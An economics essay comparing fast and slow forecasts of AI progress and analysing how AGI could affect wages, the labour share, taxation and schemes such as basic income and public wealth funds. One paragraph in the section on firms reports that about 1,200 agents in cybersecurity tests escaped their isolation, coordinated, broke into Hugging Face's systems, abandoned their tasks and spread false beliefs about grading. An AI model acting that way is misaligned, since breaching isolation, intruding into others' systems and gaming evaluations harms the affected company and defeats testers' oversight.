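The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress in what AI can do. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would allow it to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

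Lifland and colleagues argue that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of reaching that speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent.

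The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can take over a company's coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slight further changes, and the large jump came in November. That jump depends heavily on a rough estimate for a single company, and would be much harder to justify with a figure near the bottom of METR's range. Still, people who underestimated AI in 2026 have often had to correct themselves. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster says that by early March her January prediction about the length of software tasks AI could handle looked too cautious.

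Narayanan thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly end jobs, even if AI soon builds its own successors. He and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor call their view "AI as normal technology", though they compare AI with the industrial revolution. In their view, AI affects the economy in four stages. Developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and organisations restructure around them. Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun even in software, where people took up AI agents early. He adds that much of the delay comes from outside the laboratory. A new medicine, for example, may need ten to fifteen years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, even if AI designed it.

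His team at Princeton also tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, and a firm could then give it only those. If it fails at random instead, somebody has to check everything.

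In July Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere near the great leaps of human scientific creativity, but a few months later it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which weakens part of his case. The computer-checked proof does fit very well with his broader claim that AI does best where people can check the answer. He also makes an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, that would make AI's effects unprecedented.

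The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because one is mainly about what AI will be able to do and the other about when organisations will change. The main disagreement is over whether AI could do the work of adapting organisations. If it becomes better than experts at virtually everything, it could redesign a hospital's procedures, draft the new rules and train the staff, which would speed up the slowest of Narayanan's stages. But it could not consent on people's behalf, and it could not easily shorten trials that have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. The case for slow change therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from limits like these.

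Several developments would help to show which view is right:

| What to watch | Would favour change within a few years | Would favour change over decades |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at AI companies | Companies dismiss most of them and progress still speeds up | Companies keep hiring people to choose problems and check results |
| Reliability of AI agents | Agents almost always repeat their successes | Agents grow more accurate but still fail unpredictably |
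| Hospitals, universities and government offices | They reorganise jobs and procedures around AI by about 2030 | Staff use AI inside the old procedures |
| New firms | They take large markets from established firms in a few years | They need a generation to do it |
| American growth | It stays well above 2.5 per cent for several years | It settles near 2.5 per cent |

Growth is the weakest of these tests in the short run, because building data centres raises it even if nobody uses them productively. The state of AI research at the end of 2027 may also be a weak test. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic has paused the training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and OpenAI has also called for a slower pace without giving details. Lifland and colleagues assumed no such slowdown, so if the companies slow down substantially,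 the absence of a superhuman researcher in 2027 would not show that their forecast was wrong.

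## Jobs, wages and firms

Cowen predicts that plenty of jobs will remain after strong AI arrives, but he says little about what they will pay. Nearly everyone could keep working but earn much less, and economists disagree about how far wages might fall.

### Comparative advantage when machines are better at everything

Comparative advantage is the usual reason for expecting people to keep working alongside machines that do everything better. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 10 building inspections, while a person can manage only one of either in an hour. Each machine inspection then means ten fewer contracts, compared with one fewer for each human inspection. If a contract sells for $1, a firm gives up $10 for every building its computers inspect, so it does better to leave them on contracts and pay a person up to $10 an hour to inspect.

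This works only while computing power is scarce, meaning that every hour of it has some other valuable use. Suppose companies build data centres until an hour of computing rents for $5. A machine inspection then costs 50 cents, so no firm will pay a person more than that for an hour's work. The person still has a comparative advantage in inspections but cannot live on the pay. Comparative advantage predicts who will do which work, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage.

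Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, notes that before the industrial revolution land was scarce and labour plentiful, and populations grew until wages fell to subsistence. Industrialisation made labour the scarce input, and since then output in advanced countries has grown about twentyfold and wages have risen with it. For an economy with AGI and capable robots, he writes production as Y = A F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is technology, K is ordinary capital such as buildings, L is labour and M is machines that can replace workers. Because the formula adds L and M, one more machine has the same effect on wages as one more worker, and companies can build machines much faster than the human workforce can grow.

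How far wages fall depends on how much ordinary capital and technology also grow. If ordinary capital earns a steady 40 per cent of income, a tenfold increase in L + M alone cuts the wage by about 60 per cent. If ordinary capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its original level, and better technology raises it further. Wages collapse in this model only if the new machines grow faster than the ordinary capital they work with.

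### The computing cost of replacing a worker

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on the same Anthropic council as Cowen and Korinek, turned the 50-cent problem into a general result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do any task given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He separates work that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy and advancing science, from work that people would miss but the economy could outgrow, such as crafts and live performance. His argument then runs as follows:

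1. An economy can keep growing only if it gets more of every essential kind of work. The number of people is fixed, so machines must eventually do some of each kind.
2. Once machines do a kind of work, a person who does it merely saves some computing power. An employer will pay what that computing power is worth and no more.
3. Where people keep a kind of work entirely to themselves, they earn less than this, because otherwise firms would automate it.
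4. Computing power keeps growing and the human contribution does not, so the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers) shrinks towards zero.

Restrepo points out that a very large country trading with a small one usually goes on producing both goods and sets their prices. AI is the large country here, so machines may keep doing the same kinds of work as people, although trade theory sometimes gives the impression that each side will specialise completely. In his model, the cap on wages does not fall to zero, because extra computing always produces something of value and so keeps a price.

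Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they did not, some could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. The argument covers only total wages, so translators could lose heavily while nurses gained. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But people in the zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to outbid data centres for both. Restrepo thinks AI would help expand the supply of these, which is plausible for energy but less so for urban land.

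His result describes a distant limit. He puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even on the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as all the computers, so there is no reason to expect the labour share to approach zero soon. The comparison may be too reassuring, though, because a computer can draft contracts without imitating everything a lawyer's brain does.

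The effect of automation on workers during the transition depends partly on what limits its pace. If the limit is computing power, firms automate tasks gradually and workers move to others, but if it is knowing how to automate, each discovery can eliminate a kind of work at once. People whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn large premiums, which they lose once machines can do the last of those tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also find that wages can change dramatically well before machines can do every task.

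Critics of Restrepo look for work that machines cannot take over. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) focuses on physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects are harder for machines than mathematics. If automating an essential physical task takes enough computing power, people can go on doing it for a long time, and workers keep a positive share of income. This objection would weaken quickly if robots improved as fast as chatbots have.

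*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that people must set goals, check what AI produces and carry liability, and that without them the economy would fill with work that only looks useful. Checking seems the least secure of these roles, since computers already check the proofs that AI writes. Liability is more durable because a court needs someone with something to lose, but a company can carry it with only a few employees.

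### The labour share and the elasticity of substitution

Economists often describe how well machines replace labour with a single number, the elasticity of substitution. A common formula for output is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where K is capital (including machines), L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). If firms compete and pay each input what it adds, the labour share is (1 − a)L^r divided by everything inside the square brackets.

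With a = 0.4, L = 1 and capital at 1, the labour share is 60 per cent. If capital rises to 100, the change in that share depends on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1.5, r is one third and 100^r is about 4.64. The capital term rises to 0.4 × 4.64, or 1.86, while the labour term stays at 0.6, so the labour share falls to 0.6 / 2.46, about 24 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and 100^r is 0.01. The capital term shrinks to 0.004, and the labour share rises to about 99 per cent.

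| Elasticity | Labour share when K = 100 | Output (1 at the start) | Wage (0.6 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 1.5 | 24% | 14.8 | 3.6 |

Workers earn more than twice as much in the last row as in the first, although their share of output has fallen sharply, because output has grown so much. In this formula, more capital raises the wage unless it replaces labour perfectly, in which case the wage does not change. Wages fall when a new technology raises a, the weight on machines. If a jumped from 0.4 to 0.9 before anyone had built more machines, the wage would drop from 0.6 to 0.1. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would rise to about 1.8 once capital reached 100, but people would have to live through years of low wages before then.

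In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that AI and robots will move the world into the last row. The title alludes to Thomas Piketty, who warned in 2013 that wealth would keep concentrating without strong redistribution. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when more machines made workers more valuable, but will be right about a future in which machines need no workers. Most estimates for past decades do put the elasticity below 1, but they come from studies of machines that needed operators, so they cannot settle what happens when machines run themselves.

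A better objection concerns what people buy. The same arithmetic applies if K stands for the things machines make and L for services that customers want from a person. If customers treat the two as poor substitutes, a hundredfold increase in machine-made goods makes them so cheap that nearly all spending goes to human services, and the labour share rises. Patel discussed this with Trammell and Imas in a June 2026 interview. But machines will also make new kinds of things, which will compete with human services for the same money. Someone who would never replace her hairdresser might still spend less on haircuts to pay for a treatment that adds ten years to her life. The labour share therefore depends on future tastes, which nobody can measure yet, as well as on what machines can do.

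### Why pay may fall before jobs disappear

Restrepo's model leaves out firms, but what people earn depends heavily on whom they work with. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence, which is skill at a task such as coding, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others without losing information or pursuing conflicting goals. Greater competence raises what each member produces, and better coordination lets the firm grow larger before meetings and misunderstandings outweigh the gains from growth.

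Imas and colleagues give a worked example with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, writers the reverse, and coordinators score 1 at both but are unusually good at helping others work together. The measure of a team's competence penalises any weakness, so a coder alone scores 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers scores 5. The best firm size is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is the members' average coordination. For coders and writers c is 0.75, which gives a firm of six. At 0.95 the best size would be 34, and at 1 or above there is no limit. They call the limit on the size of human firms the Coasean ceiling, after the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why one giant firm does not employ everybody.

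When an AI arrives that only matches the average person in both abilities, pay for coders and writers falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and pay for coordinators from 2.41 to 1.30, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. All fourteen people keep their jobs. Their mixed teams still outperform copies of the AI, but firms can run as many copies as they like, so output grows, its price falls, and people lose much of the premium they earned for being scarce.

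If AI then becomes superhuman at coding and writing but no better at coordination, coders and writers earn 0.39 and coordinators 0.48. Coordinators now earn the most despite having the worst scores on every task, because they make capable AI copies work better together. If AI coordination improves instead, one giant AI firm takes over the large market and some coordinators lose their jobs. Human teams survive in a smaller market, where demand is too low to make a giant firm worthwhile. Coders and writers in that market keep their jobs even when AI has just passed everyone in both abilities, though Imas and colleagues do not work out what happens as it improves further.

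The example illustrates why Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. But it relies on people accepting low pay. Anyone who stays out of work gets only 0.25, so a job at 0.39 is still worth taking. Imas and colleagues then raise that fallback to 1. As AI slowly improves at tasks, a mixed firm now gradually sheds all its coders and writers. If AI improves at coordination instead, jobs are unaffected until its coordination ability reaches about 0.85, when firms made up entirely of AI undercut the human ones and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs together. A country with high minimum wages or generous benefits might therefore see unemployment before it saw falling pay.

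Firms could shrink, grow and then shrink again as AI improves. More competent agents let a manager do more with fewer staff, which fits the growth of one-person companies. Past the coordination threshold, production in large markets can concentrate in one AI firm. As AI improves further, that firm needs fewer and fewer agents to satisfy its customers, so it shrinks without losing its hold on the market, which would make headcount a poor measure of economic power.

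Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and they think AI agents still coordinate badly. They cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks. They also cite a case from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in cybersecurity tests, which should have been isolated from one another, found a shared store of software and exchanged 70,000 messages. Seven hundred of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a breakdown because the agents abandoned their assigned tasks and spread false beliefs about how their testers would grade them. However, the agents organised the break-in without instructions, so they can work together. They are hard to direct, which would put off a careful employer, but better training might fix that sooner than it would fix an inability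 to cooperate.

### What the figures show so far

If pay is affected before employment, the labour share should fall before unemployment rises. Workers received 52.7 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent while real hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent. Between the second and third quarters, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent with no increase in hours worked.

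Most of the fall in the US labour share happened before language models existed, although a falling share is roughly what one would expect if AI were holding down pay before it reduced employment. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the share from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. It has mostly stayed between about 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, so the latest figure is slightly below that range. Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent is also close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

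A second measure looks worse. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that pay and benefits are on course to make up less than half of national income this year, for the first time since 1929. This measure covers the whole economy but leaves out what self-employed people earn, so an employee who resigns to run a one-person company lowers the workers' share even if she earns as much as before.

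Evidence about young workers is more specific to AI. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) says employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. It cites two studies, one of them its own. Slower growth does not mean that employment fell, and employers cut back on recruiting beginners for many reasons besides AI. Still, one would expect AI to affect beginners early, since a firm can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone.

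So far the American figures look most like the mildest of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. With that smaller share, the economy would have to grow by a third to keep workers' total pay the same.

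### The jobs Cowen expects

Cowen thinks gathering data for AI could become the second-largest sector of the economy, after healthcare. People have never recorded most of what happens in the world. He expects humans to do most of the collecting even when good humanoid robots exist. He admits they might eventually run out of new data, but he doubts it.

Cowen's prediction is weaker on pay than on the number of jobs. Data can be valuable without its collectors being well paid. If anyone with a phone can film a street, competition will keep wages low, and Restrepo's cap will fall each time robots and sensors get cheaper. People have more bargaining power when the data is about them, such as their medical history, because they can refuse to hand it over. Their payment would be more like a royalty than a wage. Cowen also suggests letting AI developers use companies' data for a fixed fee without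 asking permission. A similar rule for personal data would take that bargaining power away.

He also expects many more people to run experiments or take part in them. This work is harder to automate because clinical trials are limited by their need for people. Cowen expects regulators to keep requiring human tests even after AI simulations become trustworthy, so a government could end much of the demand for this work by changing the rules. Few people could make a career of being test subjects. Those who tried would probably be the ones who most needed the money, and they would bear the risks of new medicines for everybody else.

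The third growth area is helping other countries adopt AI, which Cowen calls "imperialism" in what he says is a neutral sense. He imagines an American going to Kenya and saving lives by helping people there use AI in a way they find acceptable. He argues that foreigners will want a person to listen to them and reassure them, whether or not AI could do it better. That is believable, since clients already pay consultants partly for reassurance. It is less clear why they would choose an American or a Briton. A Kenyan who knew the same tools would have the advantage of also knowing Kenya, so Americans and Britons could expect to lead only until others caught up.

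### Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the leisure dividend

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and would work about fifteen hours a week. He was roughly right about the wealth, but people still work much longer than he expected. Cowen notes that even Germans, who work less than most, work 30 to 32 hours a week.

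Keynes reasoned that people who could satisfy their needs in less time would stop work earlier. A worker whose real pay rises from $10 to $60 an hour can earn her old living in a sixth of the time, and economists call the resulting tendency to work less the income effect. But an hour off now costs her $60 instead of $10, which encourages her to work more (the substitution effect). People also found new things to want, and many wanted to keep up with neighbours who were getting richer too.

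Much of the extra leisure came at the end of life instead, as people retired earlier and lived longer. Keynes's forecast looks less wrong if working hours are averaged over all of adult life. Someone who works 32 hours a week from 20 to 63 and dies at 85 has averaged about 21 hours a week as an adult. If she lived to 112, the age Cowen mentions when he imagines AI extending his own life, the average would be 15.

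Cowen expects AI to exaggerate this pattern, with years of intense work followed by a long "leisure dividend". He sees the advantage of learning AI early as an unusually strong substitution effect. He finds such a lopsided life odd because economists usually assume that people like to spread leisure and spending evenly over their lives, much as they eat three meals a day instead of one enormous one.

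Restrepo's model suggests a harsher reason to hurry. If the wage premium for skills that machines lack will vanish once machines acquire them, an 18-year-old has reason to earn as much as possible before then. She might be as busy as Cowen's AI maniacs, but for reasons that have little to do with meaning. A 50-year-old lawyer who loses his premium would have more leisure earlier than planned, but not the savings to enjoy it.

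Someone also has to pay for a long retirement. Cowen gives the example of Britain's "triple lock", which he considers a terrible idea. It raises the state pension every year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 per cent. Contributions from earnings pay for most of that pension, so if retirement gets longer while labour's share of income falls, governments will have to find the money elsewhere.

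## Taxes, transfers and ownership

Longer retirements would be only one of the costs if a smaller share of national income went to workers. Rich countries raise most of their revenue by taxing people's earnings and what they buy with them, so a large fall in wages would cut revenue just when more people needed help. Governments would have to find something else to tax and then get the money to the people who had lost wages.

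Governments have managed comparable changes before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the personal income tax of the early twentieth, the growth of estate and wealth taxes in the mid-twentieth century and the later rise of value added tax (VAT). Each followed a major shift in the economy, sometimes belatedly. Governments mostly added the new arrangements to the old ones instead of replacing them.

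### A worked budget

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers earn 50 and pay 30 per cent of it in tax, while owners of capital earn the other 50 and pay 15 per cent. The government collects 15 from workers and 7.5 from owners, 22.5 in all, and workers take home 35.

Suppose AI halves what workers earn without making the economy any larger. Workers now earn 25 and take home 17.5. To keep its own spending at 22.5 and replace the 17.5 of take-home pay that workers have lost, the government needs 40. Workers contribute 7.5 of that at the old tax rate, so owners, who now earn 75, have to pay the other 32.5, which is a tax rate of about 43 per cent.

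The rate is nearly three times the old one, yet owners still keep 42.5, because the tax takes only the income that moved to them from workers. But it also reduces the return on new investment. An owner who used to keep 85 cents of each extra dollar a machine earned would now keep 57.

The answer changes a great deal if AI also makes the economy larger:

| Case | Output | Workers earn | Revenue at the old rates | Revenue needed | Capital tax needed |
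|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 50 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 15% |
| Wages halve, output stays the same | 100 | 25 | 18.75 | 40 | 43% |
| Wages stay the same, output doubles | 200 | 50 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 5% |
| Wages halve, output doubles | 200 | 25 | 33.75 | 40 | 19% |

When output doubles and workers still earn 50, revenue rises by 15 with no change in tax rates. If public spending stayed the same, the capital tax could fall to 5 per cent. But teachers, nurses and pensioners would expect their incomes to rise with everyone else's. If public spending doubled too, the government would need 45, and the capital tax would have to rise to 20 per cent. Even so, the worst case for public finances is AI that can replace workers but does little to raise output. Faster growth makes almost every scheme below affordable.

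### What to tax

Higher taxes on wages would not close the gap. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate that a tax on wages can raise at most a share s/(1 + es) of output, where s is labour's share of output and e measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If e is 0.5, the maximum falls from 40 per cent of output when labour's share is half to 22 per cent when it is a quarter. Collecting that 22 per cent would take a tax rate of 89 per cent.

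Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxing consumption while people still do most of the spending. A 25 per cent tax on top of every price means that $100 buys $80 of goods. This is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on wages combined with a single 20 per cent levy on the wealth people already have, so it falls on owners of capital as well as workers. It doesn't change the reward for saving, because it cuts what a dollar buys by the same proportion this year and in thirty years. A tax on the income from capital reduces that reward. At 5 per cent interest, $100 grows to $432 in thirty years, but only to $232 if each year's interest is taxed at 43 per cent. People then have less reason to save, and firms build fewer machines.

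Most countries already have a value-added tax (VAT). Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) notes that every member of the OECD except the United States has one. Businesses help enforce the tax because they need proper invoices from their suppliers to reclaim the VAT they pay. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that raising all current American tax revenue from consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

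Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax takes proportionally more from them. Korinek and Lockwood assume that the government also pays everybody an equal sum, which makes the whole system progressive. A sudden switch to a consumption tax would tax pensioners twice, since they paid income tax when they earned their savings and would pay again when they spent them. In the model's limiting case, where no labour is left, the ideal tax rate has no upper limit. At 900 per cent, an owner's $100 would buy $10 of goods and the state would share out the other $90, yet he would still have reason to invest. In practice, owners would shop abroad or have their companies buy what they wanted, and everybody would do more for themselves at home.

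A harder problem with a consumption tax is that the very rich do not spend most of what they earn. Someone who reinvests a billion dollars a year pays no consumption tax on it, while gaining control of more and more of the economy. This helps to explain why Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, rank the options differently. They argue that production needs both physical equipment and people or AI to direct it. Once AI can do all the directing and copy itself onto any available computer, equipment becomes the bottleneck, and the owners of computers and robots receive nearly all income. Growiec and colleagues conclude that only measures aimed at the ownership of that equipment, or at the income from it, will reduce inequality for long. A consumption tax also helps in their framework, but less, since it falls on wages as heavily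 as on profits.

This ranking is based on inequality alone. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's saving decisions out of their framework, so a capital tax that stopped firms building robots would score as well as one that did not. Korinek and Lockwood model saving carefully but treat the economy as closed, so nobody can move capital abroad. A finance minister would have to consider how a tax affects both saving and the movement of capital abroad.

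Korinek and Lockwood drop consumption taxes for a later stage in which AI systems, or a few owners with nothing left to buy, reinvest almost everything. The government must then tax the capital directly, and they treat this like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at about 4 per cent. The tax applies to the whole capital stock, including that year's growth, so it takes far more than 4 per cent of the profits. If growth is 20 per cent a year and people care more about evening out their consumption over time, the best rate rises to about 11 per cent, because there is little point in going short today for the sake of much richer successors. The model's least safe assumption is probably that a government could still collect tax from an AI that owned everything.

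Economists favour taxing land because nobody can move it abroad or make less of it. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets to the list of things to tax. But Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income. In the worked budget, even a tax that took all of that income would raise less than 5 towards the extra 17.5. Officials would also have to separate the value of a site from the value of the data centre on it.

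In theory, taxing monopoly profit does no harm, because a firm that earns more than it needed to justify an investment would have invested anyway. In practice, it is hard to tell such profit from luck. Suppose an investor puts $10 into each of ten AI start-ups, nine of which fail while the tenth pays back $150. She has made $50 on her $100, but an official who looks only at the winner sees a profit of $140 on $10. If the state takes half of the $140, she is left with $80 and would have done better not to invest. A fair tax would also have to refund half of her $90 in losses, leaving her with $125. Few governments would want to pay such refunds to investors in failed AI companies.

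Korinek and Lockwood sort taxes aimed at AI by whether they fall on equipment or consumption. A tax on chips or robots is a tax on capital and discourages people from building them. A token tax is charged on the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. It works like VAT if only private customers pay it, but if hospitals and factories pay it too, it discourages them from using AI in their work.

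According to Growiec and colleagues, a token tax could at first reduce inequality even more than a general capital tax, because few people own AI companies. They expect this effect to disappear as AI software becomes plentiful and its share of income shrinks. That forecast would be wrong if a few companies retained enough market power to keep prices high.

Governments could also tax computers and robots by selling permission to build them. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments cap the total number of machines, auction tradable permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Evasion is harder because the state knows about each machine before it is built. However, the cap holds back output, so the plan makes most sense for a government that wants slower growth in AI for other reasons.

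Taxes can also change what inventors work on. Korinek and Lockwood describe a proposal by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz to tax robots so that firms put more effort into tools that make workers more productive. This could raise wages directly and reduce the need for transfers. The tax stops working once labour is worth very little, because by then no tool would make a person worth hiring.

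### Getting the money to people

The main proposals differ in how much control they give people over the machines that earn the income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank them from least control to most, starting with gifts from the rich. A basic income gives citizens a little more control, a public wealth fund more still, and personal ownership of capital the most of any common proposal. Trammell and Ho give no costs, but the worked budget allows rough estimates for the case where wages halve and output does not grow.

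**Basic income.** The government pays everyone the same sum with no conditions. If the lost 17.5 were shared equally, each person would get 17.5 per cent of output per head. In the United States, where output per head is about $90,000, that is nearly $16,000 a year for every adult and child, close to the official poverty line for someone living alone. Total payments would equal total losses, but few people would receive the amount they had lost. A family of four on low wages would get $63,000, while a single lawyer who had lost a $200,000 salary would get back less than a tenth of it.

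A basic income that does not fall as the recipient earns more gives nobody a reason to refuse work, although the taxes that fund it may. Growiec and colleagues report that trials have found only limited effects on how much people work, but note that no country has yet adopted a permanent basic income. A fixed sum would matter less as the economy grew, so the law would have to link it to output or profits. The people paying the tax would have reason to lobby for a weaker link, and any parliamentary majority could freeze or abolish the payment.

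A **negative income tax** is a payment from the state that shrinks as a person's other income rises. With a guarantee of $16,000 and a taper of 40 per cent, someone with no income gets the full amount, someone earning $20,000 gets $8,000, and the payment reaches zero at $40,000. If people above that point pay 40 per cent tax on the excess, each person ends up with the same amount as under a $16,000 basic income paid for by a 40 per cent tax on all other income. Someone earning $20,000 has $28,000 under either system, and someone earning $100,000 has $76,000.

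The two schemes differ mainly in administration. A negative income tax moves far less money through the treasury, which makes it look cheaper, but the tax office has to know each person's current income, so someone who lost her job in March might wait months for help. The taper also weakens the incentive to work, since low earners keep only 60 cents of each extra dollar before any other tax. A parliament could cut this payment more quietly than a basic income, because only poorer people would notice a steeper taper.

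Under a **job guarantee**, the state offers a job at a set wage to anyone who wants one. If the wage is $30,000 a year, and supervision, tools and premises add $10,000 per worker, ten million participants would cost $400 billion a year, compared with $300 billion for sending each of them $30,000. The jobs are better value only if each person's work is worth more than the extra $10,000, to the public or to the person doing it. That becomes less likely the more easily a machine could do the same work.

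Korinek and Lockwood point to a result that tying payments to work raises welfare only if work does some good that people ignore when they decide whether to take a job. It might, for example, give their days a structure they had undervalued, or keep their town politically calm. Otherwise people are better off receiving the money and choosing for themselves whether to work. A job guarantee also draws staff away from private employers who pay less than the state, which some of its supporters see as an advantage. A government could end the scheme by closing it to new applicants, and a strike threat from those already on it would carry little weight if their work did not matter much.

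With a **public wealth fund**, the government owns shares and uses the returns for its citizens. Alaska pays its residents a dividend, while Norway spends the money on public services. In the worked budget, a government that kept its tax rates unchanged would need to own a third of the country's capital. The fund would earn 25, the private owners of the rest would pay 7.5 in tax, and workers would pay another 7.5, for the required total of 40.

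Buying a third of all capital would be enormously expensive, and share prices already include the profits investors expect. Such a fund earns the most if it buys before most investors realise how valuable AI will be. Korinek and Lockwood therefore regard public shareholding as a kind of insurance. If AI disappoints, the returns will be modest, but the government can still tax wages. However, a government that depends on AI companies' profits has a reason to regulate them gently. Ministers could also raid the fund in a bad year, which they could not do with shares that belonged to individuals.

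**Universal basic capital** would give every person a stake in productive assets, so that income comes from ownership as well as from wages and transfers. The United States has made a small start with a 2025 law that gives each child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account containing $1,000. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by the age of eighteen, which is too little to replace anyone's wages.

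Growiec and colleagues describe a more ambitious plan in which large firms must hand part of their stock-market value to a public fund, which issues equal shares to everyone. If firms gave the fund new shares worth 1 per cent of the total each year, the public would own a third of the firms after about forty years. At 3 per cent a year, it would take thirteen years. A country that began only after wages had collapsed would need a faster and much more painful transfer.

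Owning capital has an advantage over a basic income, since dividends grow with profits without any further vote. But if people can sell their shares, many will, and ownership will become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues would forbid people to sell or accumulate shares. A share that its owner can't sell is much more like a state pension than ordinary property, though it still pays out if the company moves abroad. A legislature could tax the dividends away, and the controlling shareholders could decide not to pay any.

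Trammell and Ho give several reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash, even though people could use cash to buy shares. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership of capital may also protect everybody from a few rich people with armies of machines. Some American founders saw widespread gun ownership as a similar protection. Finally, a large fund may be able to make investments that small savers cannot.

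To show how far the idea could go, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a kill switch for some piece of equipment. A person could then withdraw capital as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. They admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a bad version would be very dangerous. The switches would also give blackmailers and foreign hackers a new target.

The underlying fear is that governments will stop supporting people whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already pay large sums to disabled and elderly people. Support for pensioners is a weaker precedent than it seems, because most voters expect to become pensioners themselves. The closest parallel to permanently unemployed adults is people on unemployment benefit, and governments have often been less generous to them. Voters may become more generous once most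 of them are unemployed too.

### How researchers and companies compare the options

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), a DeepMind Institute essay, compares eleven policies on the agency they give people, their effect on welfare, their feasibility and how well they would last across different futures. Judging agency separately from welfare is sensible, because a generous monthly payment could keep everyone comfortable while leaving them with no say in how the economy runs. The most feasible policies are also not necessarily the ones that would still work if wages collapsed. A wage subsidy, for instance, is easy to introduce now but would be useless if employers stopped wanting workers at any wage.

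A Google DeepMind paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses twenty-four labour, welfare and tax measures across scenarios that run from mild disruption to an economy without labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. The attraction of a negative income tax is that it costs little if wages hold up, because few people qualify, and payments grow without a new law if wages fall.

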